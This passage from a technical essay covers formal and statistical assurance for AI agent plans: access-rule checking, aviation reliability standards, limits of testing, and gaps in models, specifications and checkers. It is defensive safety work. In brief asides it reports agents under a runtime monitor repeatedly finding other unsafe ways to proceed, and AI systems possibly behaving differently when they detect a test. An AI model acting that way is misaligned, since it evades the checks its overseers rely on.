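Suppose an agent that may read files from a code repository asks for unrestricted access to the same site. The solver might return a request to delete a file, which the new rules would allow but the boundary forbids, so the reviewer can see exactly what is wrong with the proposal. If the formula has no solution, the new rules allow nothing outside the boundary.

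The question is narrow because it concerns one request, with a few fields such as the address and the type of operation. The solver doesn't have to unroll a sequence of steps, so the formula doesn't grow with the length of the agent's run. Because the check covers only one request at a time, it can't detect harm from a combination of permitted requests, such as reading a confidential file and then uploading it.

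Even narrow questions can be hard in the worst case. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano et al.) describes Zelkova, a tool that compares access rules at Amazon Web Services (AWS), and notes that the problem it solves is PSPACE-complete. A more restricted rule language can make such comparisons easier. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives decidable comparison as one reason OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for confining agents, is adopting the Cedar language. AWS says its analysis tool for Cedar gives no false positives, so every violation it reports corresponds to a request that the rules allow.

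Small mistakes in rules are easy to overlook. In an example from Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), a rule allows ports 80 and 443, but only in production. An agent tries to simplify the rule and leaves out a pair of brackets, so the new version allows port 443 everywhere. A solver can find this difference by searching for a request that one version allows and the other blocks.

AWS Greenlight, a service released in preview in December 2026, checks for conflicting rules and for paths to forbidden resources before the agent starts (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). While the agent works, the service only has to check each tool call against the approved rules.

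### What to do with an unknown verdict

A checker that runs out of time, or whose over-approximation is too coarse, returns "unknown". This must not count as a pass. Otherwise, if a planner keeps revising its plan until the checker accepts it, the planner could succeed by making the plan too complicated to check.

When a plan can't be checked in time, the simplest response is to reject it and ask for another. This works if waiting does no harm and a simpler plan is likely to exist. Alternatively, the system can verify only the first steps and a safe way to stop after them, then check the next part while it carries out the first.

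If standing still is dangerous, as it is for a car in moving traffic, the system needs a fallback that has already been verified. The check must also finish early enough for the system to start the fallback. For the automated car, the deadline is the point where the previous fail-safe trajectory departs from the intended one.

The last option is to ask a person, who may know something the model leaves out. Any driver could have supplied the right-of-way rules behind 33 of the rejections near Munich, but not within 50 milliseconds. An agent's request to change a permission can usually wait longer. The person should see what the checker couldn't establish, because they can't make a judgment from "unknown" alone.

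All four responses delay or prevent some good plans. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with a monitor that checks what coding agents do to files and networks. If a script reads one file and then writes another, for example, the monitor assumes the second may contain data from the first. This helps it catch leaks, but the monitor also wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless agent runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on another.

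Those percentages are for whole runs. An error rate for single actions adds up over a long plan. If a checker wrongly rejects 1% of safe actions and its errors are independent, a plan of 30 safe actions has a 26% chance of being interrupted at least once.

An operator can measure this before enforcing verdicts by running the checker on recorded plans, as Pek and Althoff did with their test drives. Greenlight similarly shows which recorded tool calls a proposed rule would have blocked.

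## How much assurance does a plan's criticality demand?

A plan's *criticality* is how much harm its failure would do and how reversible that harm would be. The greater the harm, the lower the acceptable probability of failure, and the more evidence is needed. Suppose a delivery company accepts an average loss of 10 cents per flight from failed plans. If a failure destroys a $2,000 drone, a plan may fail on at most one flight in 20,000. If the drone falls on a crowd and the failure costs $10 million, the limit is one flight in 100 million. To show with 95% confidence that a plan meets these limits by testing alone, the company would need about 60,000 test flights without a failure in the first case and 300 million in the second.

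### One failure in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes limits of this kind for the systems of large passenger aircraft. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts possible failures by severity and gives the highest acceptable probability of each per flight hour. The last column below shows how long a single aircraft would have to fly without such a failure to demonstrate, at 95% confidence, that it meets the limit.

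| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Failure-free flying needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 hours (4 months) |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) |

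The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all of Concorde's systems together should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed an aircraft has at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, or one per billion hours. An operator who starts from a total acceptable risk similarly has to divide it among all the plans that could cause the harm.

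The FAA requires both a calculated failure rate of one in a billion and that no single failure lead to a catastrophe. It doesn't rely on the calculation if experience shows that the failure can occur.

### What the standards ask of software

Engineers can tell how often a pump or a valve fails from records of past breakdowns, but software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from mistakes present since the first flight. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, because nobody can determine all their states or there would be too many tests. It therefore accepts *development assurance*, a disciplined process of writing, reviewing and verifying requirements. The process must be more rigorous the more severe a failure would be.

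DO-178C is the usual guidance for aircraft software. It assigns software to level A if a failure could be catastrophic, and to levels B, C and D if a failure could be hazardous, major or minor. Software meets level A when its developers have done a prescribed amount of work, not when it has reached a particular failure rate, such as one in a billion. For example, tests must execute every statement at level C, and also every outcome of every decision at level B. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome.

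A supplement called DO-333, RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), lets developers replace some of these tests with proofs. It doesn't require proofs at any level, but gives credit for whichever objectives a proof meets. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, explain that measuring which statements a test has executed makes no sense for a proof, so the developers have four other tasks:

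- justify every assumption behind the proof
- show that the requirements prescribe an output for every input
- show that outputs depend only on the intended inputs
- look for code that serves no requirement

Airbus has replaced tests of individual functions with proofs for parts of the software on its A380, A350 and A400M aircraft. This took less effort overall, particularly because it made maintenance easier. Engineers still tested the assembled software, including its timing and its interaction with the hardware.

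IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). It sets separate limits for functions that work continuously and for functions that act only when something goes wrong. Its 2010 edition also rates verification techniques at each level. "Probabilistic testing" is its term for statistical testing.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use | Failures per demand | Probabilistic testing | Formal proof |
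|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 1 in 100,000 | below 1 in 10 | no recommendation | no recommendation |
| SIL 2 | below 1 in a million | below 1 in 100 | recommended | recommended |
| SIL 3 | below 1 in 10 million | below 1 in 1,000 | recommended | recommended |
| SIL 4 | below 1 in 100 million | below 1 in 10,000 | highly recommended | highly recommended |

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that, according to another part of the same standard, very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate by probabilistic testing. For continuous use, demonstrating even the highest failure rate that SIL 4 allows would take 300 million failure-free hours. For a function that acts on demand, 30,000 failure-free demands are enough. An emergency landing routine is therefore much easier to test to SIL 4 than a planner that steers the drone continuously.

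*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) summarises several standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronic systems. It rates each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it, and the rating determines how rigorous the development must be. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, such as when a system misjudges what its sensors detect. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to components that use AI, and UL 4600 gives a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind a safety claim.

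Machine learning, however, rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. A neural network has no line of code that an engineer could trace to a requirement. Developers therefore depend more on testing, which works worst at the highest levels of criticality.

### Where testing runs out

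A simulator that completes 1,000 one-hour flights every second would take 35 days to produce the 3 billion failure-free runs needed for the catastrophic limit. A company could afford to run it, but the result would apply only to the simulated world. A fleet of 1,000 real aircraft would have to fly day and night for 342 years to complete as many flights.

Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software that is allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. Software at that limit fails once in 10 billion hours on average, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

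Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs. At those rates of improvement, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

They also rejected having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the output. If three versions each fail once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Measuring how often versions fail together takes as much testing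 as measuring the whole system's failure rate. Taking a vote among language models on a plan raises the same problem, because the models may share the same mistakes.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked at what a clean record says about the future. If an assessor begins by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

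t / (t + s).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. To bring the probability of failure in the next hour down to one in a billion, the assessor would need about a billion failure-free hours.

The best-known figures for cars come from the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*. Kalra and Paddock started from the 2013 death rate on US roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and assumed 100 self-driving cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

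| What the test should show at 95% confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no one dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Death rate lower than that of human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 500 years |

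Less severe harm is much easier to measure because it is more common. Showing that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do takes 3.9 million miles without an injury, or about two months of driving. A larger fleet of 3,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in five months, but all of them would be in traffic before anyone had the evidence for releasing them.

### Counting what was known before the test

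These calculations leave out anything the developer knew before testing, such as a proof that the emergency brakes respond in time. Bayesian inference can include such knowledge. It starts with a *prior distribution*, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate is, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete prior distribution, and when a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's details.

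*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, the developer's engineering goal, and wants to claim that it is at most p, a less demanding limit. Many prior distributions fit this belief, and the method uses the one that supports the claim least. When testing produces no failures, that distribution puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. After n clean miles, the odds that the claim is true are then at least

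θ/(1 − θ) × ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))ⁿ.

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which requires

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the human death rate from the RAND study and set the engineering goal 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident that the developers have met the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, and one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. RAND's figure was 275 million.

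The required distance also depends heavily on θ. With θ at 95%, it is zero, so an assessor who starts out too confident can approve a car without any test. Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving θ from the share of similar systems, verified in the same way, that later turned out to have no safety faults. This approach treats a proof as strong but fallible evidence.

After a single death, the method requires far more miles than the classical calculation. To claim a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles, while the classical calculation gives 243 million.

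Prior evidence helps less at the catastrophic limit than one might expect from the car figures. An assessor who is 90% confident that a system fails at most once in 10 billion hours still needs 830 million failure-free hours to claim a rate of at most one failure in a billion hours. That is 3.6 times fewer hours than without the prior evidence, but still about 95,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft.

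Evidence also loses value when conditions change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and its maker wants to use it in another. If the assessor is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs another 19 million clean miles there. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, because no record from the first city can remove the doubt about the second. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the old evidence reduced weight, as a compromise between discarding it and counting it in full.

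The records must also be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad studied logs that show when a car's safety monitor was wrong but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that such logs can lead an assessor to dangerously overestimate the monitor's reliability, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

### Faster tests and proofs of smaller parts

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception to their argument, for systems that make decisions rarely but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that makes ten decisions per second needs over a million years of testing to reach their target. A system that makes one decision per day needs 1.3 years, and one that makes one per month needs 16 days.

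They considered this irrelevant to flight control, but it suits some AI planners. If a program writes one delivery schedule a day, 1,000 computers could do its 1.3 years of testing in about half a day. This assumes another program can judge each schedule just as quickly. A language model that takes a minute to write a schedule would need 600 times as long.

Simulation can also run faster than the real world. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues. Importance splitting and importance sampling can reduce the number of simulated runs further. None of these methods reduces the real driving needed to check whether the simulator is accurate.

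Another option is to verify only the part of the system that safety depends on. Zhao and colleagues point out that many self-driving cars have a relatively simple subsystem, possibly without any machine learning, that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Engineers can verify this subsystem by established methods even if they can't verify the planner. Pek and Althoff's online verifier works on the same principle and kept the car safe even when the planner chose speeds at random.

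Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous action once in 10,000 hours and a runtime monitor misses one in 100,000 of those actions. Together they let through one dangerous action in a billion hours. Testing could support both figures if the planner ran for 30,000 hours without proposing a dangerous action and the monitor caught all of 300,000 dangerous proposals. But the proposals used to test the monitor have to resemble the planner's real mistakes. If fog confuses both the planner and the monitor, the monitor will miss far more than one in 100,000 of the mistakes made in fog.

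### How much is a proof worth?

A proof does not justify assigning a plan a failure probability of zero. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim. A proof can be wrong because the prover has a bug, or it can be correct but irrelevant because the model or the specification is wrong.

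Suppose one proof in 1,000 has such an error, and a plan with a faulty proof fails on one run in 100. Someone who knows only that a plan has been proved safe should then expect it to fail on a given run with probability

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

If each run lasts an hour, this is 10,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures. Meeting that limit would require no more than one faulty proof in 10 million, and nobody has enough experience with proofs to support such a figure.

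Very few plans carry this risk. Of 1,000 proved plans, 999 never fail and one fails in about one run in 100. Around 300 real runs of that plan would give a 95% chance of seeing it fail. A modest number of trials is therefore still useful after a proof, as long as failures in them do little harm.

### When is a stronger check worth buying?

Most plans can't cause a catastrophe, and for these an operator can compare costs directly. Suppose a plan would fail with probability p₁ after the current check and p₂ after a stronger one, and a failure would cause a loss L. If the stronger check costs C and the delay it causes costs D, it is worth buying when

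(p₁ − p₂) × L > C + D.

Suppose a software agent has written a plan to delete old customer records. A language model has reviewed the plan, but there is still a 1% chance that the plan also deletes current records, which would cost the company $500,000. A formal check would reduce this chance to 0.1%. The check takes $300 of an engineer's time and delays the work by a day, which costs another $500. It reduces the expected loss by 0.009 × $500,000 = $4,500, so it is well worth the $800 it costs.

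A second check at the same price might reduce the chance of failure from 0.1% to 0.05%. That would save only $250 on average, so the company should stop after the first check.

Sometimes the delay from checking a plan does more harm than the check prevents. Suppose the drone with the original, unsafe plan is carrying a defibrillator, and each minute of delay lowers the patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points. A two-minute check that removes the plan's 3.5% chance of failure would lower the patient's chance of survival by 10 points through delay and raise it by at most 3.5. If a failed flight endangers nobody else, the operator should launch at once, and should verify plans for such emergencies in advance.

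The comparison has two weaknesses when the possible loss is very large. First, it depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. If a failure would cost $10 billion, a $1,000 check is worth buying even if it lowers the probability of failure by just over one in 10 million, a difference too small for any practical physical test to detect. Second, the operator may not bear the whole loss. A company that loses only a $2,000 drone in a crash, while the people below suffer the rest of the harm, has a reason to buy too little checking. Fixed limits like the FAA's don't depend on what a failure would cost the company.

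### Plans that can be undone

Suppose the company spends $50 to copy its records before the agent deletes anything. A wrong deletion would then cost only $2,000 in staff time to repair. The formal check would save 0.009 × $2,000 = $18 on average, so it would no longer be worth its $800 cost. The expected total cost is $70 with the copy alone, compared with $1,300 with the formal check alone.

This works only if someone notices the mistake while the copy still exists. If more than about 17% of wrong deletions go unnoticed until the copy is gone, the average loss rises above $89,000 and the formal check is again worth its cost.

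Repetition can also change whether a check is worth its cost. If the agent runs the same plan every night, the company pays for the check once and saves $18 each night, so it recovers the cost after 45 nights, provided nothing the check relies on changes.

No backup can reverse a leak or a crash, and a payment to a fraudster is often unrecoverable. The company can still limit the harm by acting in stages. If the agent first deletes 1% of the records and an employee inspects the result, a mistake at that stage costs about $5,000 instead of $500,000. For an irreversible action that cannot be done in stages, such as launching a drone over a crowd, all the assurance has to come beforehand.

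## Where does each guarantee stop?

Every check of a plan depends on work it doesn't cover. Someone has to describe the world, decide what the plan must never do, write both in a formal language, trust a tool, and carry out the plan as written. A mistake in any of these can let a dangerous plan pass. An operator knows the step limit of a bounded search and the error margin of a statistical test, but usually nobody knows how large these other errors are.

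### The model differs from the world

The Remote Agent software planned and carried out activities aboard NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft for a few days in May 1999. One component wrote the plans, and another, the Executive, carried them out by running many tasks at once. As Havelund, Lowry and colleagues recount in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center checked part of the Executive in 1997, during its development.

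Tasks could interfere with each other, for example if one turned a camera on while another turned it off. To prevent this, each task locked the settings it relied on, and a background program compared the locks with the spacecraft's actual state. The group spent about 12 person-weeks reducing 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model of these locks. SPIN usually searched the model in less than 20 seconds, and its results revealed five errors. According to Remote Agent's programmers, other methods would probably not have found them.

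One error concerned how the background program went to sleep:

1. It compares the number of events so far with the number it last saw.
2. If there are no new events, it sleeps until the next one.

If an event arrives between these two steps, the program misses it and goes to sleep anyway. The group suggested blocking all other tasks during those steps.

Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999 and stopped working properly within a day. Two processes were in *deadlock*, each waiting for a signal from the other. The cause was the same mistake in another part of the Executive, one that programmers had written after the 1997 check. Nobody had run SPIN on that part, because the group had set out to evaluate the method, not to approve the software.

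SPIN's results were correct for the 1997 model, but the model covered only the locks. More than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground did not reveal the deadlock either. Even under realistic conditions, 300 hours without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one per 100 hours, and at that rate a 20-hour flight has an 18% chance of failing. The test conditions also differed from those in flight, and the deadlock depended on exact timing, which varies with the operating system and the other tasks running.

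After the failure, the Ames group tested whether model checking could have found the error. Over a weekend, some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, and others modelled them without being told where the error might be. SPIN reported the deadlock. But members of both teams had recognised the pattern from 1997, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have found the error in the whole program without that clue.

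The models were also informal simplifications. In the weekend model, the event counter went from 2 back to 0 to keep the number of states small, so three events in quick succession would look like none, which could cause a false alarm. Other simplifications can hide real errors, and the group had no proof that theirs didn't. It later built a tool that replaces such counters with true-or-false conditions, as in predicate abstraction, and computes a simplified program that covers every run of the original.

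A wrong model affects some checks more than others. The drone's failure rate of 3.5% is based on the assumption that attempts fail independently, each with probability 0.02. Suppose one day in ten is windy, and attempts fail with probability 0.11 on windy days and 0.01 on other days. The average is still 0.02, but the original plan now fails on 5.9% of flights because the failures are concentrated on windy days. Adding more runs won't reveal this if the simulator treats all attempts as independent.

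The proof for the guarded drone still holds, because it covers every pattern of failures. But it no longer applies if wind makes an attempt use more battery than the 6 units the proof assumes.

### The specification leaves out what people meant

*As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) describes a planner for farm robots. A user states a mission in ordinary language, one language model writes a plan, and another writes a formula that SPIN checks the plan against. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds, a rough guess at the length of the field. The field measures about 285 by 275 feet, so the robot would have had to leave it. The language models had these measurements, yet the published results list what appears to be the same mission as a success in all five attempts.

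The plan matched the farmer's request, but the request left out something the farmer would have thought obvious. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that checkers also need constraints that apply to every mission. An engineer could write each constraint once and add it to every specification. The planner's formulas exclude the operator "always", so the constraint here would have to be "stay in the field until the mission is finished". The model would also have to include the robot's position, because a correct sequence of actions can still take the robot through a fence.

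People can also weaken a rule without knowing what will happen. Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, had 12 people try a planning assistant with a slider for the strictness of each rule. In one scenario, hospital rules required an escort for everyone moving between rooms. One participant set this rule to 70% to leave room for negotiation. VeriPlan is less likely to check a rule with a lower setting. Even when it checks such a rule and reports a violation, it can still mark the plan valid. Four participants said they didn't understand what the percentages did.

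### The translation into logic is wrong

A complete requirement can still be translated into the wrong formula. Dantas and colleagues call specification the field's bottleneck because language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of planning tasks into PDDL on Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark. The lower figure is GPT-4o's, and newer models do much better.

In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had language models write a task's objects, starting state and goal in PDDL, given a PDDL file of available actions and a plain-language description of the task. An automatic procedure accepted a translation if it followed PDDL's rules, a planner could solve it, VAL approved the resulting plan, and a language model acting as critic found the translation faithful. The researchers then compared the translations with reference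 versions. The table gives the range of results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

| Tasks | Accepted by the procedure | Same meaning as the reference | Exact match with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks, carrying balls, painting floor tiles | 98–100% | 93–100% | 77–100% |
| Depots, deliveries, satellites | 93–100% | not measured | 61–98% |
| Tasks involving time or numbers | 93–100% | not measured | 7–25% |

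An exact match requires the same objects, facts, goal and quantity to optimise, though names can differ. This is stricter than necessary. On the Planetarium tasks, Opus 4.7 got the meaning right every time, but without a worked example only 77% of its translations matched exactly. The low figures for tasks involving time or numbers therefore don't mean that most of those translations were wrong, but their true accuracy is unknown. The procedure's high acceptance rate doesn't reveal it either, because a planner can solve a wrongly translated task and VAL will confirm that the plan solves that task.

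Informal language seems manageable when there is little to translate. Balyo and Chrpa (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six language models on goals video game testers wrote in their own words. All six translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The errors came from ambiguous wording and from things the game's formal model couldn't express.

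An accuracy of 96% is still low for a specification with many rules. *Soteria*'s airline policy has 24 formulas. If each had a 96% chance of being correct, and the errors were independent, all 24 would be correct only 38% of the time. So people still have to review the formulas, as *Soteria*'s researchers did.

A checker can also reach the right verdict from a wrong translation. When Ramani and colleagues had GPT-5 translate PlanBench plans for a model checker, 99.4% of the plans the method accepted were valid, and it accepted 93.3% of valid plans, excluding cases without a verdict. These figures give an F1 score of 96.3%.

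That score measures only the verdicts. The researchers did not systematically check whether the generated models had the right meaning, and they report that some passed verification without fully reflecting the plan's intent. Suppose a generated model omits the rule that a block must have nothing on top before the hand picks it up. The verdict will still be right for every plan that clears the block first, but it will be wrong for a plan whose only mistake is not clearing it.

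To catch translation errors, the farm-robot planner uses one instance of Claude Sonnet 4 to write the plan and another to write the formula. Neither sees the other's work, and at first they compare only the number of tasks. A program called Spot then generates sample runs that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5 judges whether they match the user's request. If GPT-5 rejects them, Claude rewrites the formula. Once GPT-5 approves them, SPIN checks the plan against the formula, and Claude rewrites the plan if there is a violation.

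This worked in 63 of 70 attempts, five for each of 14 missions. The system detected 16 conflicts and resolved 10 of them. One mission asked for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean two readings at each tree, one at each, or two between them. GPT-5 rejected the first interpretation, and Claude corrected the formula.

Two instances of the same language model may misread a request in the same way, and SPIN will then report no error. GPT-5 provides a more independent check, but it checks only a sample of the runs that the formula allows. If only a few of those runs are dangerous, the sample may include none of them.

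VeriPlan instead asks the user to check each rule. GPT-4 assigns each rule in the user's request to a template, turns it into a formula and translates the formula back into ordinary language. The user then confirms the rule or asks for another attempt. Participants rated the full system significantly higher for performance, usefulness and satisfaction than a version without this step. Without it, five of the 12 participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system kept getting their rules wrong. The study did not measure how many of the confirmed formulas were correct.

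A user who reads only the ordinary-language version can miss an error in the formula. The paper's own list of examples contains a rule that a robot must keep cleaning until it finishes or its battery runs out. The printed formula requires, at every moment,

robotCleaning U (cleaningComplete ∨ ¬robotBatteryDead),

where U means "until". The "not" sign before robotBatteryDead is a mistake. With it, the robot may stop whenever its battery is *not* dead, so a fully charged robot doesn't have to clean at all. Another example requires four people to reach a room, but its formula names the same person four times. These may be misprints that never affected the software, but the sentences next to them look perfectly correct.

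### The checking tool has a fault

The critic that Rosa and colleagues used was unreliable. They checked by hand 24 translations from their main experiments, in which GPT-4.1-mini was both translator and critic. The critic accepted 12 of them, three of which were wrong, and rejected 12, eight of which were right. The sample was small, and they chose it to cover different kinds of cases, so these counts don't give overall error rates.

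A faulty checker can also lead a model to break correct work. GPT-4.1-mini tried to repair translations that failed the automatic checks, using the feedback from those checks. On the depot, delivery and satellite tasks, the repairs lowered the share of exact matches from 67% to 57%.

Conventional tools can have faults too, including those that prepare a model for checking. After the Remote Agent failure, the Ames group used a translator called Java PathFinder to convert its Java model into SPIN's language. The translator had 6,000 lines of code, far more than the 700 lines the group was investigating. A bug in the translator could have made SPIN check a program different from the Java model.

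Faults that cause false alarms are easier to discover than faults that hide violations. If a tool rejects a plan, it can usually supply a counterexample, which an engineer can try on the original. The Ames group confirmed in this way that all the errors in its 1997 model were also in the real program. When a tool accepts a plan, there is no counterexample to try, but an independent proof checker can recheck the argument for accepting it.

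Statistical testing depends most on the program that decides whether a run failed. Suppose a number of clean runs would rule out failure rates above p if the program caught every failure. If it misses a share m of failures at random, the same runs rule out only rates above p/(1 − m). For example, if it misses half, 2,995 clean runs rule out rates above 0.002 instead of 0.001. If it always misses one kind of failure, such as brief contact with a cable, the test sets no limit on how often that kind occurs.

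### Execution departs from the plan

According to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), the first sign of Remote Agent's failure was that it did not send the expected command to shut down the ion engine. The component that issued commands had stopped, while other parts of the software kept running. Checking the plans, as Smith and colleagues later did with SPIN, could not have prevented this, because a correct plan doesn't help if the program carrying it out has stopped.

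The farm robot's guarantee also covers only the high-level plan. SPIN checks steps such as "move to the northernmost tree", but not the detailed movements that the robot's software generates from them. Zuzuárregui and Carpin ran the missions only in simulation, so their results don't show how a real robot would handle mud or a blocked path.

A language model may depart from a plan while carrying it out, so *Soteria* needed a runtime monitor as well as verified plans. But a monitor may prevent the agent from finishing its task. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which monitoring blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents kept finding other unsafe ways to proceed.

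### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want to use this kind of verification for powerful AI systems in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that such systems should have three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
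- a *verifier*, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model

Guarantees vary in strength. The strongest is a proof that the system always meets the specification. Where that isn't possible, the verifier can prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation. More weakly, it can estimate that limit with a method that approaches the correct value as computing time increases.

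The proposal also addresses some of the gaps. Its world model should include every effect that matters for safety and, where possible, allow more behaviour than can really occur. Developers can use several world models or specifications if they aren't sure which is right. The verifier should produce evidence that others can audit. Ideally, society would decide collectively which risks are acceptable.

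Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in powerful systems, because its results hold only under conditions similar to those tested. A self-driving car may drive a million miles safely, but this record becomes weaker evidence of safety if human drivers start to behave more aggressively around it. An AI system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

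*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) answers critics who doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough. It argues that the model has to be sound but not exact. For example, a model can give a correct upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature without predicting its value. Pek and Althoff's car verifier already relies on a model of this kind.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal took shape, commented on Ammann's post that it is "risible" to claim that such models can be both sound and informative. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates use simple, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but near-future AI to argue that it is necessary. Another commenter points out that the proposal is meant to cover AI systems that can exploit human psychology, and asks how anyone could build a sound model of that psychology.

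A model that allows every possible human reaction to a message would be sound, but almost no plan that involves talking to people could pass verification. This problem is less severe for batteries, vehicles and software permissions, where engineers can set limits that are both reliable and narrow enough to be useful.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, suggests avoiding some of the hardest modelling by putting a small "gatekeeper" between the AI system and the world. The gatekeeper would allow an action only with a proof that it meets the specification. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board, so the gatekeeper would need no model of biology. This moves the risk from the model to the specification, because the gatekeeper would allow a harmful sequence if the board had approved it by mistake.

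Hatfield-Dodds also argues that anyone who had a real guarantee wouldn't need the runtime monitoring that advocates recommend. This would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but the proposal's guarantees depend on the world model, and monitoring can reveal when the model is wrong. If the drone measures how much battery each attempt uses, it can land as soon as the figure exceeds the 6 units assumed in its proof. In reply to another critic, Martinez Suñe points out that the proposal doesn't promise a failure rate of zero, since the specification can allow some probability of harm.

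Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware" because it had no convincing demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old. Omohundro expected AI to make formal proofs widely available, and Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries support that prediction. But those proofs rely on a model of a processor, which engineers design to follow a written specification, so they are little evidence that anyone can model a crowd or a farm equally well.

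### Sampling the real system

A tester can avoid the model gap by running the plan on the real system. Testing a drone in real wind, for example, requires no mathematical model of the wind. The test also includes the software and hardware that carry out the plan, and an observer may notice harm that nobody thought to specify, such as a robot driving through a fence.

This is practical when runs take few resources and failures do little harm. For instance, a software agent can carry out its plan on a copy of a database, with the same tools it would use on the real one. The test conditions still have to match the conditions the plan will run in. Remote Agent's ground tests, for example, did not reproduce the timing that caused its deadlock.

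The table shows how each gap affects the three regimes. Formal proof and bounded model checking share a column because the same gaps affect both.

| Gap | Formal proof and bounded model checking | Statistical testing in a simulator | Statistical testing on the real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model differs from the world | Weakened | Weakened, including by wrong probabilities | Avoided if test conditions match real use |
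| Specification leaves something out | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened, but observers may notice unexpected harm |
| Translation is wrong | Weakened | Weakened if a formula decides which runs fail | Weakened if a formula decides which runs fail |
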